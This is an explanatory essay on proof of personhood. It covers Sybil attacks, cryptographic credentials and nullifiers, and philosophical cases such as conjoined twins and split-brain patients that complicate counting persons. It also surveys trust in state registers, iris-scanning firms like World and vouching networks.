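# Proof of personhood: why no oracle can verify that an account belongs to a unique human

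## What it would take to verify one human behind one account

Proof of personhood is the attempt to show that every account in a system belongs to a real human who holds no other account there. Something like it is needed by online polls, cryptocurrencies that want to pay everybody the same amount, and discussion sites that want to keep banned spammers from returning. These systems count accounts as a substitute for counting people, but the two numbers diverge because opening a second account usually takes almost no money or effort. Computer scientists use the term Sybil attack for one party opening many accounts to pose as many people.

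In November 1999, students at MIT rigged a poll on Slashdot, a technology news site, by voting repeatedly. Such sites tried to prevent this by allowing one vote per IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Ford and Strauss (2008) point out in *An Offline Foundation for Online Accountable Pseudonyms* that this did little at MIT because the university had received 2²⁴ addresses, about 16.8 million, in the internet's early days, and most were unused. Meanwhile, people who shared one address through an employer or internet provider could be blocked from voting once someone else at that address had voted.

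Suppose 1,000 people vote, 600 for one option and 400 for the other. One person on the losing side can win the vote 601 to 600 by opening 201 extra accounts. If a fund divides a fixed sum equally among N honest accounts and one person adds k fake ones, that person collects k/(N + k) of the money, so the loss grows gradually with each fake account. With 10,000 honest accounts and 10,000 fakes, that person collects half the fund. If the system instead pays a fixed amount per account, the loss has no upper limit.

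Ford and Strauss attribute misbehavior online to disposable identities rather than to anonymity. They compare the alternative to a masked ball that admits no latecomers. The hosts can throw out a guest who misbehaves without unmasking him, and he cannot return in another costume. Proof of personhood therefore differs from checking names, because it has to limit each person to one account but can keep that person's identity private.

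In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur, a Microsoft researcher, named the attack after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. Ford's 2006 draft, *Sybil Parties*, described a "Human Recognition Problem". Two years later, he and Strauss published their remedy, a yearly "pseudonym party" where anyone who turns up in person gets one certificate and a hand stamp that takes days to wear off. A 2013 post on the Ethereum Blog, *Bootstrapping a Decentralized Autonomous Corporation Part 3 Identity Corp*, described a hypothetical company that would only issue people cryptographic identity documents. In 2014 Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, posed the design of a "unique identity system", with exactly one token per human, as an open problem for cryptocurrencies. The term "proof of personhood" dates from 2017, when Borge, Kokoris-Kogias and colleagues combined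 pseudonym parties with newer cryptography in *Proof-of-Personhood*. A now-archived project page from their university, EPFL in Lausanne, lists a first test party that November and a fourteenth a year later.

The best-known attempt in late 2026 is World, formerly Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it. About 17.9 million people had signed up by April, by the company's own count, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). In October, World's check became available to all of Zoom's enterprise customers. But Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call*, noted that some of the first financial firms to try it, or their crypto arms, had also bought World's token.

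### Keys, oracles and credentials

In most of these systems, an account is essentially a pair of numbers. The private key is a long random number that the holder keeps secret, and the public key is computed from it by a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The holder uses the private key to sign messages, and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. A valid signature shows that someone or something with access to the private key signed that exact message. The signer could be the owner, a thief, a program, or any of several people who share a phone.

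A key serves as a pseudonym, and making a new one takes a random number and a little arithmetic. According to a post on the Freedom to Tinker blog, anyone can create as many of these pseudonyms as they like without coordinating with anyone, but binding one to a real-world identity is "tedious and messy".

Imagine a system that has received a thousand valid signatures under a thousand public keys. Perhaps a thousand people sent one each, or perhaps one person made a thousand keys over lunch. The messages could be the same in both cases, bit for bit, and any calculation on identical inputs gives identical results. More computing power does not help, and neither does better mathematics, because the missing fact is about bodies and the messages do not contain it. It has to come from an oracle: a person, institution or device that reports facts about the outside world to a system that cannot observe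 them. A volunteer with a hand stamp is an oracle in this sense, and so is a passport office or an iris camera. (Timing can carry some information. A system might require everyone to solve a puzzle in the same two minutes. But the conclusion then rests on an assumption about how many puzzles one human can solve in two minutes, and no signature can confirm that.)

The oracle usually reports its result as a credential. An issuer checks a person, takes that person's public key, and signs a statement that the holder of this key passed the check. Anyone who trusts the issuer can later verify the statement without contacting the issuer. But a plain credential also lets sites link a person's accounts. Ford and Strauss give the example of a user with a professional profile on one site and a steamy personal one on another. If both sites receive the same credential, they can match the profiles.

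A zero-knowledge proof removes the link. It shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I hold one of the credentials this issuer has signed", and the site does not learn which one. But this also lets the same holder open a hundred accounts, using a new proof for each.

Cryptographers prevent a credential from being used twice at the same service with a one-use marker called a nullifier. In simplified form, it is n = f(s, service), where s is the credential's secret and f is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. The same secret always gives the same n at the same service, but gives numbers that look unrelated at different services. The holder sends n with a proof that it comes from the secret behind some valid credential. The service stores each n it accepts and rejects any repeats.

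Borge and colleagues described a version of this in 2017, calling the marker a tag. Each attendee of their party has a private key x and an ordinary public key Gˣ, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve, on which raising to a power is easy and undoing it is infeasible. Software turns the party's published configuration file into another point, H, and the attendee brings the key Hˣ to the party. Because the base is different, the party key does not reveal the ordinary one. The organisers then publish a list of all the party keys. To open an account, the attendee signs a message in a context specific to the service, such as its web address. The signature shows that some key on the list produced it, without showing which, and checking it also yields the tag. If the tag is new, the service stores it and opens the account; otherwise it refuses.

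All this enforces one account per credential per service. Somebody who leaves enrolment with two credentials can use both, with excellent privacy.

### Four claims

"This account belongs to a unique human" is therefore four claims, and any of them can be false while the others are true. Each step in the life of an account, from enrolment to recovery after a loss, tests one of them.

| Claim | How it can fail | What tests it |
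| --- | --- | --- |
| A human is there | A program enrols, or an organiser issues a certificate to nobody | Puzzles, liveness checks, meetings in person |
| That human has not enrolled before | One person enrols twice, in two places or two disguises | A search for duplicates, or a rule that everyone enrols at the same time |
| That human controls the key | Someone enrols with a key that a paymaster generated | Checks on who makes and holds the key |
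| That human still does | The holder sells the phone, loses it, or dies | Repeat checks, recovery and closure |

People easily confuse evidence that a human is present with evidence that each account belongs to a different human. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out programs, can at best show that a human is present, because, as Ford and Strauss observe, a determined or paid person can solve one puzzle after another. People can make the same mistake with sign-up totals. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported that, by World's own figures from April 2025, there were 26.1 million World IDs but only 12.35 million "unique humans", the company's term for holders who had completed verification. The other 13.75 million IDs were accounts whose holders had not.

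The claim that the same human still holds the key can't be settled at enrolment. A careful issuer can gather evidence about the other claims that day, but no check made then can establish who will hold the key months later. Both party schemes put a time limit on their tokens (a year, in Ford and Strauss's plan), which at least reopens the question at each renewal.

Not every use needs all four. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, describes the Zoom badge as a signal that a caller is human and is the person they claim to be. A finance director about to approve a transfer cares who is on the call but hardly cares whether that colleague has a second account. An anonymous vote has little need to identify voters, but it must stop them from using second accounts to vote again. A system's success on video calls is therefore weak evidence that it could run an election.

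### Living human, person, conscious being

All four claims are about a human, and the word "personhood" suggests something grander. Three separate properties hide behind it.

Being a living human is a biological matter, so a witness or a sensor can collect evidence of it from a person's body. Ford and Strauss start from the observation that everyone has "one and only one body", and Borge and colleagues rely on the same limit.

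Legal personhood is a status that the law gives to companies as well as humans, though companies have no irises to scan. Moral personhood is the standing that makes a being's interests count in full, and philosophers disagree about who has it and why. A scanner could not settle that disagreement, because the two sides may agree on every physical fact. Being conscious means having experiences. A dog is very probably conscious but will never be eligible for a World ID. A patient under a general anaesthetic is a living human and a legal person but is not conscious if the drug is working.

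Enrolment checks aim at the living human, but arguments for proof of personhood often rely on the moral sense of personhood. Ford's *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy* (2020) contrasts digital identity, which people can lose, sell or have stolen, with digital personhood, which it treats as inalienable in the way human rights are, ending only with death or permanent incapacity. That is attractive as a claim about what people are owed, but it does not carry over to the credential, which is a file with a key attached that people can sell or lose like any other file. The clause about incapacity is also awkward, because a permanently incapacitated patient still has a living body. If incapacity ends digital personhood, the criterion must be something more than a living body.

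### What "cannot be verified" means

No oracle can verify with certainty that an account belongs to a unique human, because it works from evidence such as a face, a document or a fingerprint, and evidence can mislead. This may be what people mean when they say that nobody can verify a unique human. Blood tests and electoral rolls can also be wrong, but they are still useful. A 2020 review by Divya Siddarth and others, *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, mentions "semi-unique human" as the more realistic name for the goal.

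Others mean that nobody can do it without a trusted party. Douceur's paper, the usual source for this claim, argues that without a central authority, Sybil attacks remain possible except under unrealistic conditions. Borge and colleagues reduce the trust that attendees must place in the organisers. Their scheme needs only one honest organiser and one honest server, and nobody needs to know which ones they are. But if all the organisers collude, they can put any names they like on the published list.

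Ford and Strauss expected a pseudonym party to cost roughly as much as an election, which a United Nations study had put at $1–3 per voter in developed countries and $4–8 in stable countries with less electoral experience. At those rates, a yearly round for a billion people would cost $1–8 billion, not including participants' travel. Cheaper checks rely on things people already have, such as a credit card, phone number, home address or passport. Some people have several of each, and those who have none are left out.

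The claim that no oracle can verify a unique human can't rest on the objection to trusted parties, because that objection grants that a trusted oracle would be enough. The other two objections are that verification is never certain, which is true of almost any fact that anyone checks, and that people can get a second credential if they pay enough. Whether they will pay depends on the stakes. People will get a second credential if it costs $20 and brings in $100 a month, but hardly anyone will pay $500 for one extra vote in a poll about films.

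## Deciding who counts as one person

To refuse someone a second account, a system needs a rule for where one person ends and another begins. Designers seldom write the rule down, because almost everyone counts as one person under any sensible version of it. Ford and Strauss's remark that everyone has one body is such a rule. Douceur's proof about Sybil attacks also needs one. His model starts with a given number of "entities", each with its own connection to the network, and an honest entity presents a single identity.

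A system could count living human bodies, working brains, or sets of DNA. It could count streams of consciousness, a stream being all the experiences that one subject has together, such as the taste of coffee and the sound of a radio. It could follow the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke and treat someone as the same person for as long as memory connects the earlier self to the later one. Or it could count entries in an official list, such as a register of births.

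For a handful of people, these rules give different answers. Abigail and Brittany Hensel, American sisters born in 1990, are dicephalic twins, with two heads on one trunk, two arms and two legs. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in Canada in 2006, are joined at the head, and a strip of tissue connects their brains. In split-brain patients, surgeons have treated epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the thick band of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Patients with dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, seem to switch between distinct personalities, which may not remember what the others did. Lydia Fairchild, an American mother, is a chimera, a person whose body carries two sets of DNA because two embryos merged early in the womb.

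| Rule | Hensel sisters | Hogan sisters | Split-brain patient | Patient with dissociative identity disorder | Lydia Fairchild |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One living body | 1 or 2, disputed | 2, or 1 if joined flesh is one body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One brain | 2 | 2, or 1 if the bridge unites them | 1, or 2 if the cut divides it | 1 | 1 |
| One stream of consciousness | 2 | Probably 2 that overlap | 1 or 2, disputed | Arguably 1 | 1 |
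| One continuous memory | 2 | Probably 2 | 1 | Several, if the memory gaps are real | 1 |
| One entry in a civil register | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One set of DNA | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In every column, the register's count matches the one most people would give, but that is because a midwife or clerk has already looked at the child or children and decided how many names to write. The register leaves out anyone whom no official recorded.

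### Two heads, one trunk

Animalism is the view that each of us is one and the same thing as a human organism. If it is true, counting organisms is the correct way to count people, not just a convenient one. Jeff McMahan has argued since 1998 that the conjoined Hensel twins are a counterexample to animalism. *Animalism and the Varieties of Conjoined Twinning* (Campbell and McMahan, 2016) defends this argument against its critics.

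One argument that people are not organisms starts from the conjoined twins Abigail and Brittany Hensel. They are two people, each with her own private thoughts, and each feels touch and moves limbs only on her own side. Yet they share a liver, circulation, immune system and reproductive system, which work together inside one rib cage, so there seems to be only one organism. Both sisters stand in the same relation to it, so nothing could make one of them the organism and not the other. They can't both be the organism, because then they would be the same person. So, on this argument, neither sister is an organism, and since they are the same kind of thing as the rest of us, nobody else is one either.

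Campbell and McMahan think a person is a part of an organism, roughly the areas of the brain that make consciousness possible. Animalists have a good objection to views like this. If a woman is something other than her organism, then two things seem to be sitting in her chair, and since the organism has a working brain, it ought to be thinking her thoughts too. The reply is that the organism thinks only as a car honks, by having a part that does.

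Animalists can resist the argument from the Hensels by saying that the twins are one organism and therefore one person with two minds. Campbell and McMahan reply that, on this view, surgically removing and destroying one head would be like removing half of an ordinary patient's brain, which is a grave loss but not a killing. They think that destroying the head would plainly be murder. The animalist Stephan Blatti instead treats the twins as a borderline case, with more than one organism but fewer than two, and warns against letting moral reactions decide questions of metaphysics. Campbell and McMahan agree that such reactions shouldn't settle the matter, but they take them as a sign that everyone already believes there are two people. They also find it hard to make sense of a fraction of a living organism.

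The most common animalist answer is that the sisters are two overlapping organisms. Matthew Liao points out that they have separate hearts, stomachs, brain stems and spines, and Robert George and Patrick Lee add that each has her own skull and eyes. Campbell and McMahan reply that most of the duplicated organs serve both women. If one heart failed, the other could presumably keep blood flowing to both heads. In a passage quoted in Cheung's *Holism, Narrative, and Paradox* (2023), McMahan likens the two-organism view to claiming that a plane with duplicate controls for a copilot is two overlapping planes.

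McGee (2016), in *We Are Human Beings*, suspects that McMahan has mistaken a shared trunk for a shared organism. An organism includes its head, and here there are two heads. We can count the squares in a bar of chocolate before anyone breaks them off, so perhaps we can also count two organisms that have only partly separated. McGee calls McMahan's count a recommendation about how to classify the sisters. Even if everybody adopted it, he argues, that would show only that we classify them differently from other people. He seems right at least that the anatomy doesn't settle the count, since the two philosophers agree on nearly every organ and still disagree about how many organisms there are.

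Campbell and McMahan have a second case, which is harder for animalists to answer. In cephalopagus, the reverse of dicephalus, one head has two bodies. Doctors reported a case in 2007 with a single cerebrum (the large upper part of the brain) but two brain stems, two hearts and two spinal cords. The twins died twenty minutes after delivery. Suppose a child with similar anatomy survived and grew up with one ordinary mind and one mouth. Anyone who counts the Hensels as two organisms because of their doubled organs and brain stems should count two here as well. If people are organisms, every thought in that single head would then have two thinkers, and a system that counted organisms would give them two votes. No such person has ever lived, but the inference is hard to avoid.

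Most animalists would give the Hensels two accounts because there are two organisms, and their critics would do the same because there are two minds. They disagree about cephalopagus twins and about patients who have permanently lost consciousness. Cheung also objects that McMahan's account denies personhood to infants and people with severe dementia, all of whom a civil register includes.

A system's biometric equipment can determine, without anybody noticing, how many people it counts. If conjoined sisters have two heads and one pair of hands, an iris camera would find four eyes and presumably enrol both. A scheme that takes ten fingerprints from each applicant would find only one complete set between them and enrol one sister.

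### Joined brains

The Hogan twins have two faces, two trunks and eight limbs, so on most measures they are easier to count than the Hensels, but their brains may be connected. Dominus (2011) reports in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* that their neurosurgeon believes a strip of tissue links one girl's thalamus, which relays most sensory signals to the rest of the brain, to the other's. When the girls were two, he covered Krista's eyes, put electrodes on her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes picked up a strong response from the region of Krista's brain that assembles images, and the test also worked with the girls' roles reversed. He had not published the result, and some neuroscientists think scalp recordings are too imprecise to show which region is responding. Dominus, who spent five days with the family, once tickled Tatiana's foot where Krista couldn't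 see it, and Krista said, "Now do me."

The philosopher Tom Cochrane collected later documentary and newspaper reports about the twins in *A Case of Shared Consciousness* (2020). Tatiana can describe what either of Krista's eyes sees, and Krista can do the same for one of Tatiana's. Each can move some of the other's limbs. Yet one can sleep while the other is awake, and they sometimes fight. The material is thin, and the accounts differ on at least one detail. In Dominus's article, Tatiana objects to the taste of Krista's ketchup, while in Cochrane's version Krista objects to Tatiana's.

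Cochrane considers three possibilities: one unified consciousness, two wholly separate ones, or two that share some of the same experiences. He sets aside full unity mainly because each girl seems to regard some movements as hers alone to make, though he admits this isn't conclusive. He explains partial sharing with a musical chord. Both girls might have the very same experience of the note D, while one hears it as part of a major chord and the other as part of a minor one.

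But full separation is also compatible with "virtually all possible behavioural observations and self-reports". If Krista says that she feels a stroke on Tatiana's cheek, she may be sharing Tatiana's experience or having a second one just like it, and she would use the same words either way. Cochrane decides in favour of sharing based on a general theory that the brain produces the contents of experience in particular places. He also suggests asking the twins to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it aloud together. Success would show that information passes privately between them, but not whether they share any experiences.

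A system that counts streams of consciousness has trouble even with twins who are clearly two individuals, because streams that partly overlap can't be counted cleanly as one or two. An on-screen puzzle would do no better, since one twin might be able to solve a puzzle that only the other could see.

### Divided brains

Split-brain patients raise the question of whether one brain can support two minds. Each half of the brain mostly receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and mostly controls the opposite hand, while speech usually depends on the left half. In the classic experiments, researchers flashed a picture on the patient's left. The patient reported seeing nothing, yet could pick out the matching object with the left hand. When researchers flashed a different word on each side and asked for the object named, each hand picked a different object.

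Thomas Nagel's 1971 article *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness* went through the possible counts and rejected all of them. Speaks (2006), in *Persons, brain bisection, and the unity of consciousness*, sets out the difficulties:

- Perhaps only the left half has a mind. But if it stopped working altogether, nobody would call the patient who remained unconscious.
- Perhaps there are two minds. But the halves cooperate so well in daily life that the patient generally gets along normally.
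- Perhaps there is one badly integrated mind. But it would have to attend to two tasks at once without connecting them, and it is hard to imagine what that would be like.
- Perhaps the mind splits only during the experiments. But nothing in the patient's brain changes physically when an experiment begins.

Nagel concluded that there is no answer to how many minds a split-brain patient has. If he is right, a system that counted minds would have no correct number to record for that patient, however good its instruments were.

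Later experiments have weakened the case for two minds but have not settled the question. In *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), twelve researchers, several of whom had argued against each other in print, report that every patient tested so far can detect and locate a flash anywhere in the visual field, and can answer in speech or with either hand. So a patient who "saw nothing" may have meant only that they could not name what they saw. But most of these patients cannot say whether two shapes match when one appears on each side. The researchers conclude that the evidence is insufficient to say whether consciousness in a split brain is divided, and that the answer may not be a simple yes or no.

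Schechter, one of the twelve, had already proposed such an answer. *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* argues that each split-brain patient has two minds but is one person. If that is correct, counting streams of consciousness would give each patient two accounts instead of one.

The surgery can also be partial. Tyler Santander and colleagues scanned a new group of adult patients for *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* (2025) and found that a small remnant of the corpus callosum is enough to keep the two halves of the brain fully integrated. If a complete cut makes two minds and a nearly complete cut leaves one, a patient's number of votes could depend on a few millimetres of tissue.

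Some theorists would extend the doubt to everybody. *Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) argues that the conscious mind only appears unified, even in an intact brain. Another argument starts from hemispherectomy, the removal of one half of the brain. Patients can wake from the operation conscious, so the remaining half can support a mind by itself, and it was presumably already supporting that mind before the operation. If the same is true of the other half, an ordinary person has at least three minds: the left, the right and the whole. Few people will accept this conclusion. One can resist it by denying that a half counts as a separate mind while it is part of a working whole, but a brain scan cannot show that this denial is correct.

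### The first Sybil

Douceur took the name "Sybil attack" from his colleague Brian Zill. In a footnote, he calls it "particularly ironic" that he, the sole author, writes "we" in a paper on this subject. The source of the name is more ironic still, because it comes from *Sybil*, a 1973 book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities, and that diagnosis was later disputed.

*Sybil*, Flora Rheta Schreiber's 1973 bestseller, was presented as the true story of a woman with sixteen personalities. The woman was Shirley Mason, a patient of the psychiatrist Cornelia Wilbur. According to KBIA's *Real Sybil Admits Multiple Personalities Were Fake* (2011), reported cases of multiple personality disorder rose from fewer than 100 to thousands within a few years of the book's publication. In *Sybil Exposed* (2011), the journalist Debbie Nathan argued that most of the story rested on a lie. She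 printed a letter in which Mason told Wilbur "I am all of them" and "I have essentially been lying", as quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *"Sybil" authenticity questioned in new book*.

In her book, Schreiber had interpreted the same letter as an attempt to put off painful therapy, and two people who knew Mason have continued to say that she had multiple personalities. The *Psychiatric Times* article *Sybil Exposed* (2012) said that the concerns raised by Nathan's book extend to the diagnosis itself, and called for a more systematic look at it. Nathan's argument against *Sybil* is strong, but one fraudulent or mistaken case cannot show that every other patient is pretending. If Nathan is right about Mason, the Sybil attack is named after one woman who presented many identities to a psychiatrist, who vouched for them.

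Suppose instead that a patient's condition is genuine. Blatti uses such cases to argue against McMahan that if psychological capacities give the Hensels two separate claims to moral standing, each alternate personality should have a claim too. Campbell and McMahan reply that a personality is a set of dispositions belonging to someone, and that this individual has the moral standing. They add that therapists and patients often welcome the disappearance of an alternate personality, while the death of one Hensel sister would be the loss of a person.

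The reply works if one subject underlies all the personalities. Cochrane thinks patients with the disorder arguably keep one unified stream of experience. But under a memory rule, a personality that remembers nothing of the others' lives would qualify for its own account. The main evidence would be the applicant's claim that she can't remember, and anyone who wanted a second account could make the same claim.

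### A mother with two sets of DNA

DNA can also fail to settle who counts as one person, as Lydia Fairchild's case shows, even though a laboratory can read it without asking anyone about their experiences. When she applied for public assistance in Washington State in 2002, officials required DNA tests of her family. The results confirmed that her former partner was the children's father but excluded her as their mother. Officials suspected fraud, and she risked losing her children. She was pregnant at the time, so the court sent a witness to the birth to watch staff take blood samples. The tests excluded her as the mother of that baby as well.

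Her lawyer then learned of a woman in Boston whose doctors had traced a similar result to chimerism. Further tests found the missing maternal DNA in cells from Fairchild's cervix. Her eggs and the cells in the earlier samples had descended from two different embryos.

The laboratory had read its samples correctly, but nobody had checked the mistaken assumption that one body has one set of DNA. A register of DNA profiles could enrol Fairchild twice, once from each kind of cell, and would treat identical twins as one person. Medicine also produces chimeras deliberately. After a successful bone marrow transplant from a donor, the patient's blood usually carries the donor's DNA.

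### How officials have counted conjoined twins

Licensing offices, employers and election officials have to decide who counts as one person even while philosophers disagree. Minnesota had each of the Hensels take the driving test and gave each a licence. They later became schoolteachers, and Abigail told the BBC in 2013 that they expected one salary because they would be doing one person's job, though they might try to negotiate since they had two degrees. Neither decision is obviously mistaken, because a licence records that someone can drive, which both sisters had to show, while a school pays for a post, and they filled one between them.

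Saba and Farah Shakeel, twins from Patna, India, who are joined at the head, had a single voter card at the 2015 state election, according to Indian press reports. In the 2019 general election they voted as two people because officials had adopted a different rule, not because of any change in their bodies or new medical finding.

Sohna and Mohna Singh, twins from Amritsar who share a lower body, turned 18 in 2021. Election officials gave each his own voter card, and at the Punjab state election of February 2022 they supplied goggles so that neither brother could see how the other voted. Although the brothers were two voters, according to press reports they were on paper one employee at the state's electricity company, where they had recently started work. The job went to Sohna, and Mohna helped him.

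A secret ballot makes sense only if there is someone to keep the vote secret from, and the officials had decided that Sohna and Mohna could keep their votes secret from each other. The goggles were a practical way to do this, and a rule that counted the twins as one person would have hidden the need for them. The same goggles might not work for the Hogans if Krista can see through Tatiana's eyes.

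### Are these cases too rare to matter?

An engineer could reasonably object that nobody should design a system around a few dozen people. Dominus gives the rate of twins joined at the head as one in 2.5 million, and only a fraction of them survive. At that rate, there would be at most about seven pairs among World's 17.9 million sign-ups and 400 among a billion people. If a system wrongly gave each pair one vote, it would lose 400 votes in a billion, or 0.00004%. In a system that checks phone numbers, one person with 401 spare SIM cards could cast more extra votes than that.

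The objection is correct about totals, but the errors fall on the same few people each time. In 2015, the error took away half of Saba and Farah's vote. A system can handle this by letting a human official hear appeals, which takes little work when there are only 400 pairs.

The objection also applies only to rules that agree about everyone else, and some don't. Identical twins are about one birth in 250, so a DNA rule would merge roughly four million pairs among a billion people. A strict memory rule would count many people with dementia or amnesia as different people from their earlier selves. If the argument from hemispherectomy were right, a rule that counted minds would at least triple the count for nearly everybody. The count looks obvious only because everyone already uses a rule close to one person per head.

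No instrument can determine whether the conjoined Hensel twins should count as one person or two, just as no scanner can determine who has moral standing. Nobody would dispute that a camera would record two faces, a cardiograph would record two heartbeats, and a surgeon would find one liver.

For votes and equal payments, a sensible unit is someone who can make decisions independently of everybody else in the system. This is why almost everyone gives the conjoined Hensel twins two votes, while hardly anyone would give a split-brain patient a second one, since the two halves of the brain share a life and seldom conflict. Choosing this unit is a judgement about what votes and payments are for, and a person has to make it. Once somebody has, counting living heads is a good substitute for counting decision-makers in all but a few hundred cases per billion.

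## Choosing whose word to accept

Once someone has decided what counts as one person, someone else has to examine the applicants and report how many people they are. A website that never meets its users has to trust that report. John Douceur's 2002 paper "The Sybil Attack" is the standard argument that the website can't avoid this. Its core is four short lemmas, whose proofs Douceur calls "nearly trivial".

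### Douceur's four lemmas

Douceur imagines a set of entities, computers in his paper, that can communicate only by broadcasting messages to everyone. Some follow the rules, while the "faulty" ones can do anything their resources allow. He makes the other conditions easy for the defenders. Every message arrives within a fixed time, no entity can block another, and none has enough computing power to break the cryptography. He leaves out direct cables between machines, because a cable would establish that there is a distinct machine at each end.

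An identity is anything that persists from one message to the next, such as a public key, and a faulty entity may present many of them. Without a trusted agency, an entity can only test identities itself or rely on those it has already accepted to vouch for others.

Two entities can convince a stranger that they are different only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. Suppose each identity has to solve a puzzle that takes a basic phone one minute. A rented server fifty times as powerful solves fifty puzzles in that minute, so it passes as fifty phones. In general, an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest machine the system is meant to admit can present ⌊ρ⌋ identities (ρ rounded down). Harder puzzles don't help, because the phone still has to be able to solve them. Tests of storage or bandwidth have the same weakness.

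Computing puzzles can limit how many identities one person gets, but only if everyone solves them at the same time. If applicants can choose when to solve them, a basic phone that solves one puzzle a minute can collect 1,440 identities in a day by using a new name each time. Storage tests partly avoid this problem. The system can require each identity to store different data and keep requesting random excerpts, so an attacker can't reuse the same disk space for several identities. But these tests work only if the data fill most of everyone's disk.

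Vouching fails once enough members collude. If a system accepts anyone for whom five existing members vouch, five colluding members can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. Two colluders can do the same if their combined resources match those of seven basic machines, because they can pass the puzzle under at least five names and have those five vouch for the rest. In general, when a system requires q vouchers, f colluders can create unlimited identities if f is at least q, or if their combined resources match those of q + f basic machines. The extra f allows for rounding down, since a colluder with the resources of 3.5 basic machines can pass as only three people.

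A single attacker with one basic phone can also gain many names if the members test newcomers at different times. Suppose there are 1,000 honest members, and a newcomer still needs only five vouchers. The attacker divides the members into 200 groups of five and solves each group's puzzles in turn, using a different name for each group. Douceur shows how one solution can answer several puzzles at once. The attacker ends up with 200 names, each with five genuine vouchers. A system that could cope with fakes making up a fifth of its identities can now cope with only one attacker per thousand members.

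To prevent this, all participants would need nearly identical resources and would have to test each other at the same moment. The number of participants required to vouch for an account would also have to exceed the number of cheats in the whole system. Douceur concludes that no large system can meet these conditions.

His result is about machines that exchange messages. People differ far less in bodies than in computers, since each person has only one body. Because a crowd can also gather in one place at one time, pseudonym parties come close to meeting his conditions.

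He also does not prove that a central authority would succeed. His model has no authority, and he assumes that a trusted agency certifies people correctly. The lemmas don't apply to an authority because everyone accepts its word. If it lies or makes mistakes, nothing in the paper limits the damage.

Designers can also rely on an authority without noticing. Douceur's example is CFS, a file-storage network that derived each machine's identity partly from its IP address. This made ICANN, the body that coordinates those addresses, an identification authority. He warned that a privacy feature then planned for the next generation of addresses would undermine the arrangement. A website that allows one account per phone number relies on phone companies in the same way.

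### Civil registers

The most familiar authority is the state. Under EU law, every member state must offer a digital wallet, an app that holds a signed identity record. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2977* (2024) requires that record to be "unique for the Member State" and to contain a surname, given name, date of birth, place of birth and nationality. Two people can share all five, so states must add optional details, such as an address, when needed to tell people apart.

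Preventing two people from sharing a record is different from preventing one person from having two. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* calls an identifier "unique" if no two people share it and "singular" if nobody can get a second one. An address will distinguish two women named Maria Rossi who were born in Rome on the same day. It won't stop one Maria Rossi from having two records, and if she has moved house, her two addresses might even help her get them.

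*Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), which proposes websites that admit only visitors for whom a person vouches, treats each person as having one EU record. The regulation's wording is clearer about whether two people can share a record than about whether one person can have two. It requires states to check applicants' identities to the EU's highest standard, so the number of people with two records depends on how well each state does this. Someone with two nationalities may also appear in two countries' registers.

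A corrupt clerk could sell identities, but the buyers' records would look odd without any school, tax or medical history. A government could invent citizens in bulk, and it also controls the records that would expose the fraud. Outsiders could compare the number of credentials with independent estimates of the population. In a country of 10 million people, an estimate accurate to 1% would reveal a million invented citizens but could miss 100,000.

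Governments can also cheat by refusing people credentials. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, warn that a hostile government could keep credentials from dissidents, and they note that around 850 million people have no official identity document. Refusing real people is easier to discover than inventing fake ones, because the people refused can complain.

### A company's devices

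A private company can enrol people whom no government has registered, but then everyone has to trust the makers of its equipment. In a system like World's, each scanning device holds a secret key and signs its scans. The company's servers accept the signed scans, check them for duplicates and enrol anyone not already registered.

In *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023), Vitalik Buterin pointed out that one malicious or hacked iris-scanner manufacturer could create an unlimited number of fake people. It could sign random numbers in the right format without scanning any eyes. Searching for duplicates wouldn't help, because the invented irises wouldn't match anyone's.

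Limiting the number of devices each manufacturer can make would limit fraud, though Buterin worried that enforcing the limit would demand a lot of whoever governed the system. If a manufacturer may have 500 working devices, and the servers accept at most 200 scans a day from each, it could still invent 100,000 people a day. Investigators might notice devices that report scans all night, or that report many scans in towns where nobody remembers a queue. To cancel the fake accounts, they would need to know which device enrolled each one. Publishing that information would make fraud easier to catch, but it would also reveal roughly where and when each person had enrolled.

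Parties other than the manufacturer could also cheat. INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, warns that hostile states could tamper with World's Orbs or covertly acquire World IDs from people who don't realise what they are giving away.

A service that accepts World ID also keeps relying on the company after enrolment. According to *I-HITL* (2026), a paper on proving that a human approved an action, World's phone app can send evidence that a response came from a genuine copy of the app on a genuine phone. But this evidence is optional, and World's own server certifies the phone. The app can also compare a live selfie with the enrolled image, but the service receives no record of whether it did. *BioBind* (2026) summarises a draft design for later face checks, in which a sealed part of a cloud server would compare the images. The server would have access to the raw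 images and sign the result, so users and services would have to trust it instead of the phone.

### Vouching networks

SybilGuard, an early defence against Sybil attacks, avoided a central authority by using the links between people who know each other. As Porcelli recounts, its designers thought an authority could easily stop fakes, for instance by checking government-issued numbers. But they doubted that the whole world would trust one authority, and they expected requests for sensitive information to scare people away.

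Later networks also assume that an attacker can create any number of accounts but can't easily persuade real people to connect with them. The fake accounts would then form a cluster with few links to everybody else. BrightID, a social network for proving uniqueness, starts from accounts it already trusts, called seeds, and looks for such clusters with a modified version of the SybilRank algorithm.

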